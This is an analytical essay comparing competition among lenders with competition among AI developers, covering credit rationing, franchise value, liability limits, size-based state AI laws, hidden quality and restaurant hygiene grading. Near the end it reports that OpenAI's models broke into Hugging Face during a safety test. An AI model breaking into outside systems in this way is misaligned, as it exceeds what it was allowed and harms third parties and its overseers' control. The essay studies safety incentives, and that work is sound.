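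The study also found that as new lenders' share of applications rose, established subprime lenders rejected fewer people, but established lenders across the whole mortgage market rejected more. The rise in rejections is consistent with the winner's curse, while the fall among subprime lenders looks like lenders accepting lower loan quality to keep their customers. Entrants had slightly cheaper funding (2.7% of liabilities against 2.9%), which may have helped them put pressure on local lenders. The data did not include credit scores, so the study may have missed some changes in who was applying. Because it measured how established lenders responded to entrants, it also does not show whether the entrants themselves were less careful.

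### Accepting bad projects to keep entrants out

An established bank may have a reason to lend to people it knows are bad risks. In Petriconi's *Bank Competition, Information Choice and Inefficient Lending Booms*, borrowers can show a rival bank the loan offer they have received. If the first bank screens carefully, its offer is evidence that the borrower is a good risk, and the rival can poach the borrower without doing its own screening.

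The earlier numbers show how this could make careful lending unprofitable. Let the established bank identify all 800 safe borrowers and all 200 risky ones, and let an outside bank have extra costs of 8 per loan because it is further away. With no rival, the established bank would lend only to the safe borrowers at 20% and earn 16,000. With a rival that can see its offers, it has three options:

- Lend only to safe borrowers at 20%, and lose them to the outsider, which can profitably offer them anything above 8%.
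- Lend only to safe borrowers at 8%, keep them, and earn 6,400.
- Lend to everyone at 20%. It makes 16,000 on the safe borrowers, loses 8,000 on the risky ones and keeps 8,000.

The last option is the most profitable for the bank. An outsider can now learn nothing from an offer, and if it undercut the 20% rate, it would collect less than the 108 it needs to cover its costs. Petriconi describes the bank as having "poisoned" its own well to keep others from drinking. The bank also has less reason to pay for accurate screening, since it will ignore some of the results.

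In this account, the threat of entry weakens the established bank's safety margin even though the entrant never lends. Comparing established banks' losses with entrants' losses would miss the effect or make the established banks look like the reckless ones. Petriconi's result holds only if rivals can see who has been approved. When they cannot, the usual winner's curse makes banks more cautious as competition increases.

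### The case that lenders lend too much

The conclusion that good customers go unserved depends on what borrowers know that lenders don't. In *Too much investment*, de Meza and Webb (1987) reach the opposite conclusion by assuming that borrowers differ in how likely they are to succeed but not in what they earn if they do.

In a simple example, each borrower takes a loan of 100 to fund a project that pays 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Good borrowers, who make up 80% of the total, succeed nine times in ten, and bad ones four times in ten. Anyone who doesn't borrow can earn 20 elsewhere. On average 80% of loans are repaid, so competing lenders break even at 25% interest. At that rate a bad borrower expects to gain 30 and takes the loan, even though the project returns only 80 on average, less than the 100 it costs. Good borrowers are in effect paying for bad projects. Above 50%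 interest, bad borrowers would leave because they could do better elsewhere, but good ones would stay.

A higher price therefore improves the pool of borrowers in De Meza and Webb's model, whereas it worsens the pool in Stiglitz and Weiss's. Lenders don't need to ration credit, and an entrant that wins customers by undercutting its rivals draws more bad projects into the market. De Meza and Webb also argue that, under Stiglitz and Weiss's assumptions, investors would buy shares in the projects instead of lending to them. In *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing in Markets*, Stiglitz (1995) acknowledges that this would end the rationing in the 1981 model, and responds with a model in which borrowers know more than investors about both the risk and the average return of their projects.

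In a working paper, Keen treats the two original models as special cases of a more general one, in which loans fund too many high-return, high-risk projects and too few low-return, low-risk ones. De Meza later surveyed the debate in *Overlending?* (2002) and concluded that theory alone cannot establish whether hidden information raises or lowers total lending. For an entrant, the narrower practical question is whether good or bad customers leave first when terms get tougher.

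### Restricted AI capabilities

AI developers now ration some of their products too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It had classed the model in *Path to Astra* (2026) as its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the top of its scale. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that it plans to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

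This resembles credit rationing in that an ordinary subscriber cannot get the restricted features by offering to pay more. But the motive is different, because a bank rations when a higher price would reduce its own profit, while the damage from a cyberattack falls mostly on its victims. The restriction also isn't caused by a shortage at OpenAI, so a rival's extra computing power would not relieve it the way new money relieves a shortage of loans.

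Such a restriction probably excludes independent security researchers, small consultancies and the staff who defend hospitals or local councils, as well as attackers. A developer is likely to admit organisations it already trusts first, so those left out are probably riskier than average. If 1,000 people want the features and 20 are malicious, admitting 200 trustworthy applicants raises the malicious share of the remainder only from 2% to 2.5%, but admitting 900 raises it to 20%. An entrant that courts the unserved early would therefore find them much like everyone else. The same strategy becomes more dangerous as the established developer's access programme grows, because eventually nearly everyone still outside it will have failed or avoided a check.

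Entrants have an obvious commercial reason to court these customers if their own models are good enough at the same tasks. It is harder to tell from outside what they would be offering. A company that advertises fewer refusals may be screening its customers, or it may be letting everyone in. Only a company that screens is comparable to a lender charging 20% to people for whom the bank had no money. An entrant that releases an open-weight model cannot screen the people who use it.

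A higher price could sort customers instead, by discouraging people for whom each use is worth little. That group includes many spammers, but also students and volunteers who look for flaws in free software. A subscription of several thousand dollars would hardly deter a ransomware gang that expects a large payment, and the gang might pay with a stolen card. For low-value abuse, a higher price may therefore improve the pool of customers, as de Meza and Webb describe. For the most serious attacks, Stiglitz and Weiss's account seems closer, and raising the price could leave a developer with large security firms and well-funded criminals.

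Access terms are more promising because they can deter malicious users more than honest ones. An identity check works somewhat like collateral. An honest customer gives up a little time and privacy, while an attacker also risks prosecution. A large cash deposit would work less well because a state-backed group could afford it when a small hospital might not. A developer can also set conditions on the task, such as requiring customers to prove they control a network, by placing a code on it, before a model searches it for weaknesses. That would exclude most attackers without anyone having to judge a customer's character. However, attackers can steal identities and break into legitimate accounts, and a request to write malicious software may involve no network to check.

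Even good access terms drive away some honest customers, so an entrant may be tempted to relax the terms to win them. Suppose that of the 800 people still unserved after the first 200 gain access, 780 are honest and 20 are attackers. If an identity check would stop 18 of the attackers but also put off 30% of the honest users, an entrant that dropped it would gain 234 honest customers and 18 attackers, all paying subscribers.

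## What a newcomer has to lose: reputation, liability and size-based rules

An entrant that drops an identity check to win 234 honest customers may also take on 18 attackers. Whether the firm benefits depends on what it would lose if one of them did serious damage and the public found out. Customers might leave, a court might award damages, and a regulator might impose a fine. Small newcomers often have less to lose in each of these ways than established developers, but some newcomers have a great deal to lose.

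### Franchise value

Franchise value is the future profit a firm would lose if it failed or lost its good name. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explain how franchise value can keep a firm honest without the courts. A firm that charges for good quality and delivers poor quality makes a quick gain, but its customers don't come back. A firm will therefore keep its promises only if its future profit from sales, discounted to today's value, is larger than the gain from cheating.

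Since customers may never discover that a firm has cut its safety margin, the condition for keeping the margin becomes:

saving from cutting the margin < chance of discovery × franchise value

Suppose a developer could save $5m by skipping a round of safety tests, with a 10% chance that this comes to light and ruins the firm. A firm worth $100m would lose $10m on average, so it runs the tests, while a firm worth $20m would lose only $2m, so it skips them. Any firm worth less than $50m saves more than it loses on average by skipping. If the smaller firm also attracts less attention, so that its chance of discovery is 5%, the threshold for such firms rises to $100m.

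Klein and Leffler conclude that prices generally have to be above the competitive level for reputation to restrain a firm, because a firm that sells at cost has no future profit to protect. An entrant that undercuts everyone to win customers therefore gives them less reason to trust it, unless its owners expect to earn more later. Klein and Leffler also treat advertising as a sign that a firm will behave well. A company that has spent $50m on advertising recovers the money only if it stays in business, so a well-funded entrant can gain some trust this way before it has a track record.

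Competition can also reduce the franchise value of established firms. If the $100m firm earns $10m a year and a new rival halves its profit, its value falls to $50m and it has no clear reason to keep testing. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why US deposit insurance worked well for decades and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Banks had always had a reason to gamble, because they paid the same rate for insurance however much risk they took. Keeley hypothesised that growing competition made bank charters, or licences to operate, less valuable, and that banks then made riskier investments and held less capital. He set out to test this with data from 1970 to 1986 on 85 large bank holding companies, according to the working-paper version, Keeley (1988). The hypothesis is about established banks, so if the same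 thing happened in AI, entry could weaken every firm's safety margins without making newcomers less careful than their rivals.

### Harm larger than the firm can pay for

A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a firm ignores any damages beyond what it owns. For example, someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a possible $30,000 one.

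Suppose criminals might use a developer's model in an attack that does $1bn of damage, and better safeguards would lower the chance of this from 2% to 1%. The safeguards would save society $10m on average. A developer with $50m in assets cannot lose more than $50m, so the safeguards are worth only $0.5m to it. If they cost $2m, they would save society more than they cost, but only a developer with more than $200m in assets would buy them.

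More generally, let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm and y the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A firm that is indifferent to risk and whose assets are worth less than L minimises x + p(x)y. Its care therefore rises with its assets, and if the assets are small enough it takes no care.

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Buying the safeguards would then reduce the developer's expected payment from 2% of its assets to nothing, so any developer with more than $100m would buy them. The developer with $50m still wouldn't, because 2% of its assets is only $1m. But under negligence, a rich firm that takes the required care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may release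 a product that society would be better off without.

Liability insurance could help, but judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. With the safeguards in place, a fair premium for $1bn of cover would be $10m. The developer with $50m would spend $9.5m of that premium on damages it could never have paid itself. Shavell adds that insurance leads to proper care only if insurers can observe a customer's precautions and adjust the price. An AI insurer would have to judge the quality of a developer's safety tests, which is much harder than checking that a factory has sprinklers.

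Shavell (2005) considers another remedy, a minimum level of assets for anyone who wants to engage in the risky activity. In this example, a $1bn minimum would give AI developers much better incentives, but it would also exclude almost every start-up, however careful.

As an exception to the theory, judgment-proof firms can sometimes take too much care. If an accident would bankrupt a firm, the money it spends on safeguards is money it would have lost in that accident anyway, so it gets them at a slight discount, roughly equal to the chance of the accident. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* finds that this can lead to excessive care when precautions lower the chance of an accident, but never when they only limit the damage. If the chance of an accident is 1%, a firm would overspend only if its assets covered about 99% of the harm. A start-up with $50m facing a $1bn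 claim could cover only 5%.

The gap between newcomers' and established developers' exposure to liability depends on the size of the harm. A start-up with $50m can pay for a $10m accident, so it has as much reason to prevent one as a rich company has. A harm of several trillion dollars would bankrupt any AI developer, so established developers are judgment-proof at that scale too, though they still have more to lose.

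### Entering with a looser safety limit

The same failure can also cause more public trouble for one firm than for another. Jagadeesan and colleagues built their model of market entry on this difference. In their model, each company labels a share α of its training questions with the best-performing answer and the rest with the safest answer. It then fits a linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model but improves with more data in a similar way.

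With unlimited data, the trained model gives a blend of the two answers. If D is a measure of how far the answers differ, then:

performance loss = (1 − α)² × D

safety violation = α² × D

If D is 1 and the established firm would suffer reputational damage once its safety violation exceeded 0.64, it can label at most 80% of its data for performance. That leaves a performance loss of 0.04 that no amount of data can remove. An entrant with no safety limit can label all its data for performance, so its loss comes only from having too little data. Jagadeesan and colleagues use an estimate from research on real language models that this loss is proportional to N^(−0.34) for N data points. Ignoring constants, the entrant could match its rival with about 13,000 data points, even if the rival had infinitely many. If the rival's limit were 0.81, it could label 90% of its data for performance, and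 the entrant would need about 760,000 data points.

A looser limit helps little against a rival with a small dataset, because a shortage of data is then the main problem for both firms. If the rival's dataset is medium-sized, a tenfold increase in it raises the amount of data the entrant needs by a factor of about 5.6. The entrant's advantage also depends on the gap between the performance losses that the two safety limits would cause with unlimited data. Each halving of this gap multiplies the data the entrant needs by nearly eight, or by about fifteen once the gap is fairly small.

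The newcomer's looser limit is an assumption, so none of this is evidence that newcomers have weaker safety margins. If both firms had the same limit, no finite amount of data would let the newcomer match a rival with infinite data. If the public were more suspicious of unknown firms than of familiar ones, the established firm would have the looser limit and the advantage.

Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that strict scrutiny of dominant companies can bring more competition but also a "race to the bottom for safety". In their model, though, the established firm's safety standards are fixed and don't fall in response to the entrant. Safety suffers because all users choose the best-performing AI, which may be the entrant's. The analysis also ends once entry is possible, but an entrant that became popular would presumably attract the same scrutiny as its rival and lose its advantage.

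### Laws that depend on a developer's size

The law can also be looser for small developers. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that treat large developers more strictly. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act covers "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500m in the previous calendar year. California and New York use the same two thresholds, though Skadden notes that New York adds a third, of more than $100m in computing costs.

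A developer that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500m has lighter duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As computing gets cheaper, more of these models are likely to come from small companies. A developer could not avoid these laws by moving abroad, because they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state.

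The Illinois act, SB 315, goes further than the other two by requiring large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act itself had not taken effect in October 2026, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives its starting month as January. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

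Because the revenue test uses the previous year's figure, a fast-growing start-up can stay in the lighter category for some time. A company with revenue of $100m in 2027 and $3bn in 2028 would not count as large until January 2029, and its first audit period would begin around April. A large company entering from another industry has the full set of duties from its first frontier model, because its affiliates' revenue counts, so these laws would not explain why such a company had a weaker safety margin than established developers.

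The fines alone are unlikely to change a large developer's behaviour. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. A developer that saved $5m by skipping tests would still gain after paying the larger fine. Audits may matter more because they make discovery more likely. If they raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, the developer worth $20m would face an average loss of $10m and would keep testing. But a developer that small is probably exempt from audits, so the law raises the chance of discovery most for the firms that already have the most to lose.

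However, revenue is an imperfect guide to what a firm has to lose. A start-up with $100m in sales may be worth several billion dollars to its investors. It may also be able to build a dangerous model, which is why the states combine revenue with a measure of computing. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) point out in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that the EU's AI Act also uses a threshold based on computing operations.

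### When a weak rule backfires

Laufer and colleagues focus mainly on a firm's place in the supply chain. In their model, a general-purpose developer builds an AI system and raises its safety to a certain level. A specialist, such as a start-up selling a medical chatbot, then adapts the system and may make it safer. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product, and each firm's costs rise with the square of its own contribution to safety. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both.

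The table uses the simplest version, with the cost and revenue parameters set to 1 and the revenue split equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
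| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer invests in safety because it shares the extra revenue. If a rule sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, the developer can save money by doing nothing, since the specialist now has to reach 0.49 alone and still makes a tiny profit. The product ends up less safe than it was without the rule. The weaker minimum of 0.38 does more damage. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire in this way whenever the two firms share the revenue.

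Minimum levels for both firms have the opposite effect, doubling safety and raising each firm's earnings by a third. The firms could not have reached this result by agreement, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would profit from doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Many entrants are specialists that build on an established developer's AI model, so a weak rule aimed at them could lead the developer to make choices that leave their products less safe. The US state laws avoid this problem because they apply to the companies that train frontier models. They also require disclosure and audits, whereas the rules in the theoretical model set a minimum level of safety. That model also assumes that customers will pay more for a safer product. If they paid nothing extra, neither firm would invest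 in safety without a rule, and a minimum could only help.

### Newcomers with more to lose

Large firms often survive scandals, but most of the calculations so far treat a bad accident as costing a firm everything. Suppose that skipping tests saves a developer $5m and carries a 10% chance of being caught. An established developer is worth $10bn and would lose 0.3% of that, or $30m, if caught. Its average loss is $3m, so it skips the tests. A start-up worth $100m would go bankrupt if caught, so its average loss is $10m and it runs the tests.

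A start-up can also be worth far more than the cash it holds. If the developer with $50m could lose only its cash, it would spend little on safeguards against a $1bn accident. But if investors value the company at $5bn and an accident would end it, reducing the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth up to $50m to its shareholders. The judgment-proof problem is therefore most serious in firms that have both little cash and poor prospects.

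A large company entering AI puts its other businesses at risk. Its AI product may be worth only $20m, but if a scandal also took 0.1% off the value of a $100bn parent company, the total loss would be $120m. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss would be $12m, which is more than enough to make the company run the tests. This deterrent depends on customers blaming the parent. A company can also put a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets, and if that keeps both blame and damages away from the parent, the large entrant has no more to lose than a small one.

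*Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* describes how competition can make firms more careful because they fear failure. As profit margins shrink, banks come closer to failing and may respond by choosing safer loans. In this model, competition still makes banks less stable overall, because the loss of profit outweighs the extra caution, and it can also weaken their incentive to build up capital. An AI start-up in the same position might test its products carefully and still have a thin safety margin, because it has no reserves to pay for an accident.

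Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, challenge the franchise-value account more directly. They call the evidence that competition makes banks riskier "mixed" and show that the theory leaves out an important effect of banks competing for borrowers as well as depositors. Competition for borrowers lowers loan rates, and borrowers who pay less interest have less reason to gamble, as Stiglitz and Weiss argued.

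Suppose a borrower needs 100 and can choose between a project that is certain to pay 150 and one that pays 180 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 25% interest, the safe project earns the borrower 25 and the risky one earns 27.5 on average. At 15%, the safe project earns 35 and the risky one 32.5. A bank without rivals might charge 25%, which would lead the borrower to choose the risky project, while competition could push the rate down to 15% and make the safe project the better choice.

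*Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal, 2006) tested the two accounts on about 2,500 US banks in 2003 and a panel of banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets earned higher profits but were more likely to fail, whereas the franchise-value account predicts that they would be less likely to fail.

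However, Shaffer found larger loan losses in US cities with more banks. Both results could be right, because a bank's chance of failure depends on its profits and capital as well as its loan losses. Neither comparison proves that the number of banks caused the difference in risk. Boyd and colleagues also compare markets, so their results do not show whether new banks are safer than old ones.

It is unclear whether competition could reduce risk in AI in the same way. A hospital that pays less for a model could spend more on staff to check its answers, which would resemble the borrower choosing the safer project. But lower prices give a criminal no reason to behave better, so the mechanism has little bearing on deliberate misuse.

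### xAI, Meta and a small start-up

These accounts lead to different predictions for different entrants. Elon Musk founded xAI as a start-up in 2023, but it raised a lot of money and was famous from the beginning. Meta already had its social networks when it began releasing language models. The table compares both companies with a little-known start-up that has $50m and trains its own model.

| Account | Small start-up | xAI | Meta |
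|---|---|---|---|
| Franchise value | Weak margin if its prospects are poor, stronger if investors expect large profits | Strong margin, unless its owners expect to survive a scandal | Strong margin if a scandal would hurt its social networks |
| Ability to pay damages | Weak margin against large harms | Strong margin against all but very large harms | Strong margin against all but the largest harms |
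| Public scrutiny | Weak margin, because few people notice failures | Strong margin | Strong margin |
| US state laws | Light duties or none | Full duties, probably, if the revenue of Musk's other companies counts | Full duties |

The entrant in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model is much more like the small start-up than like Meta, though both are new to the market. If Meta accepted a weak safety margin, it would probably be because it expected a scandal to do little lasting harm to its other businesses, or because it thought the customers it could gain were worth the risk. Lack of money, obscurity and lenient laws could not explain that choice. If xAI's precautions grew along with its customer base, that would fit the franchise-value account but not rule out the others.

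## What customers can see of a product's safety

A careful developer can benefit from its reputation only if people can tell it from a careless one. Journalists and regulators may eventually find out the difference, but most customers choose long before then, often after a few minutes with a free trial. A newcomer trying to win them has more reason to improve what they notice in those few minutes than to pay for precautions they won't see.

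### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can see the colour of a shirt before paying, which makes the shirt a search good. A restaurant meal is an experience good, because the diner has to eat it to judge it. A buyer cannot judge the quality of a credence good even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, gave the example of having an appendix removed, which helps only if the appendix was diseased. Creane and Jeitschko (2012), in *Endogenous Entry in Markets with Unobserved Quality*, mention tax advisers who save time by overlooking deductions, and whose clients never learn how large the refund could have been.

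Customers can compare the prices of AI models before they sign up, and they notice refusals, delays and obvious mistakes within days. They sometimes discover that a chatbot has leaked their data or steered them towards a sponsor's product, though they may learn this only from a news story. They almost never learn how well a model resists misuse, because honest customers don't ask it to write malicious software. Rare, severe failures are just as hard for them to see.

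Suppose a strict filter wrongly refuses one harmless request in 200 and prevents one serious failure per million requests. A business that sends 10,000 requests a year will get about 50 wrong refusals a year and avoid a serious failure about once a century. If each refusal costs $10 in wasted time and a serious failure costs $1m, the filter saves the business an average of $10,000 a year and costs it $500. In most years, though, the business will notice only the $500 cost. If an entrant drops the filter and offers a free trial, customers will see fewer refusals but probably won't see the added risk.

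Customers can pool their experience through reviews and news reports, but these reveal much more about large developers than small ones. An established developer with 10,000 customers of this size and no filter would cause about 100 serious failures a year, and somebody would surely notice. An entrant with 20 such customers and no filter would average one serious failure every five years. For most of that time, nobody could tell it from an entrant that had kept the filter.

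### How hidden quality drives out good sellers

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example is used cars, of which the bad ones are called "lemons". Suppose owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. If buyers could see each car's quality, every car could sell at a price that suited both sides.

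When buyers can't see a car's quality, all cars have to sell at the same price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, owners who value their cars at more than that won't sell, and the average car on offer is then worth only about $560 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than they would have to pay, so no cars are sold.

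Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the loss of the honest businesses it drives out. He also notes that when buyers judge a seller by the average of a group, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group. A careful AI start-up is in this position if buyers can't tell it apart from other new developers. It pays the full cost of its safety tests, but the tests slightly improve the reputation of all new developers, including those that run none.

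The used-car example exaggerates the danger for AI, because AI customers can see much of what they are buying and recognise the main brands. But the problem is worse for AI in one respect. The owner of a used car can't change its quality, while a developer chooses how much to test, and one that could test carefully may see no point in doing so if customers can't tell the difference.

Creane and Jeitschko give an example in which potential entrants stay out of such a market, even though entry is free, because they foresee that entering would wipe out everyone's profit. Ten sellers each offer one unit. Half make a good product at a cost of 2.20, and half make a poor one at a cost of 1.50. Buyers can't tell which is which, and the price settles at 2.25, so every seller makes a profit. An eleventh seller would push the price down to about 2.03. Good sellers can't cover their costs at that price,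 so they would start to leave, lowering the average quality and what buyers would pay. Once all the good sellers had left, the price would be 1.50 and the remaining sellers would make no profit.

So hidden quality may protect the existing firms, much as hidden credit risk does in Dell'Ariccia and colleagues' model of banking. Creane and Jeitschko suggest that researchers who look for a collapse in quality may not find one, and should instead look for unusually high profits and surprisingly few entrants. In a variant where the good product costs 2.10, the eleventh seller does enter, and one good seller may leave as a result. Average quality falls, even though the newcomer is as likely to sell a good product as any other seller was.

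This mechanism depends on sellers looking alike and entry costing little. It fits the many small firms that build chatbots on other firms' models better than the few that train their own, because high entry costs keep the number of sellers low and the price high enough to pay for quality. It also assumes that entrants can foresee the collapse, and those that can't may trigger it.

### What it costs to earn a reputation

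A seller of good products can avoid being judged by the market's average quality if it builds its own reputation. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out what this costs a newcomer. Customers judge each seller by what it sold before, and a newcomer has sold nothing, so they will pay it only the price of the lowest-quality product. If they paid more, firms could enter, sell the lowest-quality product at a profit for one period, and leave.

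Suppose a careful product costs 100 a year to supply, a minimal one costs 60, and investors want a return of 10%. A careful entrant sells its product for 60 in the first year and loses 40. From then on it can charge 104. The extra 4 a year is worth 40 in today's money, which exactly repays the initial loss. It is also just enough to remove an established firm's incentive to cut quality. A firm that did so would make 44 in one year and then lose its reputation, and staying careful forever is also worth 44.

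Klein and Leffler had already argued that reputation requires a price above cost. Shapiro's contribution is to show that the premium does two jobs, and that it depends on how quickly customers find out what they have bought. The working-paper version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), names safety features as something buyers may fail to detect even after purchase. If d is the chance that they discover the true quality in any one year, and r is the return that investors want, then:

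price = careful cost + (r ÷ d) × (careful cost − minimal cost)

The price needed to keep a developer honest is 104 when discovery is certain, 140 when the chance of discovery is 10% a year, and 500 when it is 1%. The business in the filter example had about a 1% chance of meeting a serious failure in any year, so if each customer relied only on its own experience, hardly anyone would pay enough to keep a developer honest. The entrant is even worse off because it loses 40 every year until customers notice its product is safe.

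A new firm that cannot raise money cheaply may therefore choose a weaker safety margin. If a careful product sells for 104 but a start-up's investors want a 25% annual return, the extra 4 a year is worth only 16 to them. The start-up would lose 24 by being careful but break even by selling a product with the minimum safety margin. A large company entering from another industry can more easily fund years of losses, and it may avoid them if customers already trust its name.

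An entrant with very low prices isn't necessarily careless. In Shapiro's model, careful and careless newcomers charge the same. He also finds that a higher minimum standard makes it cheaper to enter honestly. If the law banned anything that cost less than 80 to supply, the careful entrant would lose 20 in its first year instead of 40, and the price of a careful product would fall to 102. But customers who wanted the cheapest version would be worse off.

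### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County gave diners a way to see how hygienic a restaurant was. Its inspectors had scored restaurants' hygiene for years, but the scores seem to have had no effect on where people ate. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera film of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to put the results in restaurant windows. From 16 January 1998 inspectors issued a card after each visit, with an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the score itself for anything lower. Cities within the county could decide when to make the display compulsory.

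Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants before and after they received a card. Their data included the result of every inspection from 1996 to 1998 and, for the main sample of 13,544 restaurants, quarterly revenue from tax records. After adjusting for two changes in the scoring rules, they found that compulsory display raised the average inspection score by 4.4 points, or 5.3%.

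Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. It rose by 0.7% with a B and fell by 1% with a C. The effect on scores was the same when Jin and Leslie left out restaurants that appeared to have closed in 1998, which suggests that scores rose because existing restaurants improved rather than because bad ones closed.

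However, some inspectors became more lenient once their scores determined a restaurant's grade. An unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A, probably because inspectors overlooked a small violation. Jin and Leslie therefore checked hospital records for evidence that kitchens had become cleaner, and estimated that compulsory grade cards had cut admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

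That estimate has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

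Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, still found a clear fall compared with central and northern California but no significant one compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether one county's policy could have cut illness by 20% across a whole region at once. There is some separate support from New York City, where Salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced letter grades, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). Something else may have caused that fall as well.

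Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Those findings are good evidence that customers act on safety grades and that firms work to improve theirs. How much safer the food became is much less certain.

The Los Angeles system worked partly because the county inspected every restaurant by the same rules, at times the restaurants could not predict, and posted the result on the door as a single letter. According to the Transparency Policy Project, this took about 75,000 inspections in 2003, by which time 83% of restaurants had an A, up from 58% at the start. Reputation alone had not been enough. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to keep clean, but that the grade cards still improved hygiene significantly.

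In cities that left display optional, restaurants improved their scores almost as much as where it was compulsory, perhaps because they expected the rule to become compulsory there too. But restaurants with a B or a C did not earn significantly less than those with an A. Jin and Leslie think diners assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection, although in theory customers should assume the worst of a firm that hides its grade. A new AI developer that publishes no safety results could benefit in the same way, since customers may think it just hasn't published them yet, whereas they would find it odd if a well-known company published none.

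Diners also agree on what they want from hygiene. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005), Leslie doubted that grades would work as well for US health insurance plans, because some people want the cheapest plan and others want the best care. He added that the plans might try to earn good grades even if the grades measured the wrong things. AI has both problems. Its customers want different things, so a security researcher and a parent would give the same strict chatbot very different grades.

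### Safety that protects somebody else

Diners who know that a kitchen is dirty can avoid food poisoning by eating elsewhere. Many AI safeguards protect people who are not customers, and better information would do much less to make customers choose products with those safeguards. Suppose a filter costs each of 100,000 customers $1 a year and prevents $5m a year in fraud against strangers. The benefit is fifty times the cost, but a customer who knows both figures still saves $1 a year by choosing a rival without the filter.

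Some customers would pay the dollar anyway, out of conscience or because they don't want their name linked to a scandal. Finding out how many do would require looking at what people buy. Information about safety can also help third parties by giving courts, regulators and journalists something to act on. A developer may care how they respond even if its customers are indifferent.

Harm can occur even before there is a product to buy. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test. Safety information for customers could not have prevented this. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a model's public release is no longer the important barrier because a capable model can do damage during training or internal tests.

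### What AI customers can find out

Customers have to rely on others for information about the qualities of an AI product that they cannot see themselves. The sources differ in what they cover and in who has checked the information.

| Source | What it reports | Who checks it | Can a customer compare two developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's tests and safeguards | Mainly the developer | Rarely, since each developer chooses its own tests |
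| Transparency index | How much a company discloses | Outside researchers | Yes, on openness but not on safety |
| Government evaluation | How a model performs in an institute's tests | The institute | Yes, if it publishes the same test for both |
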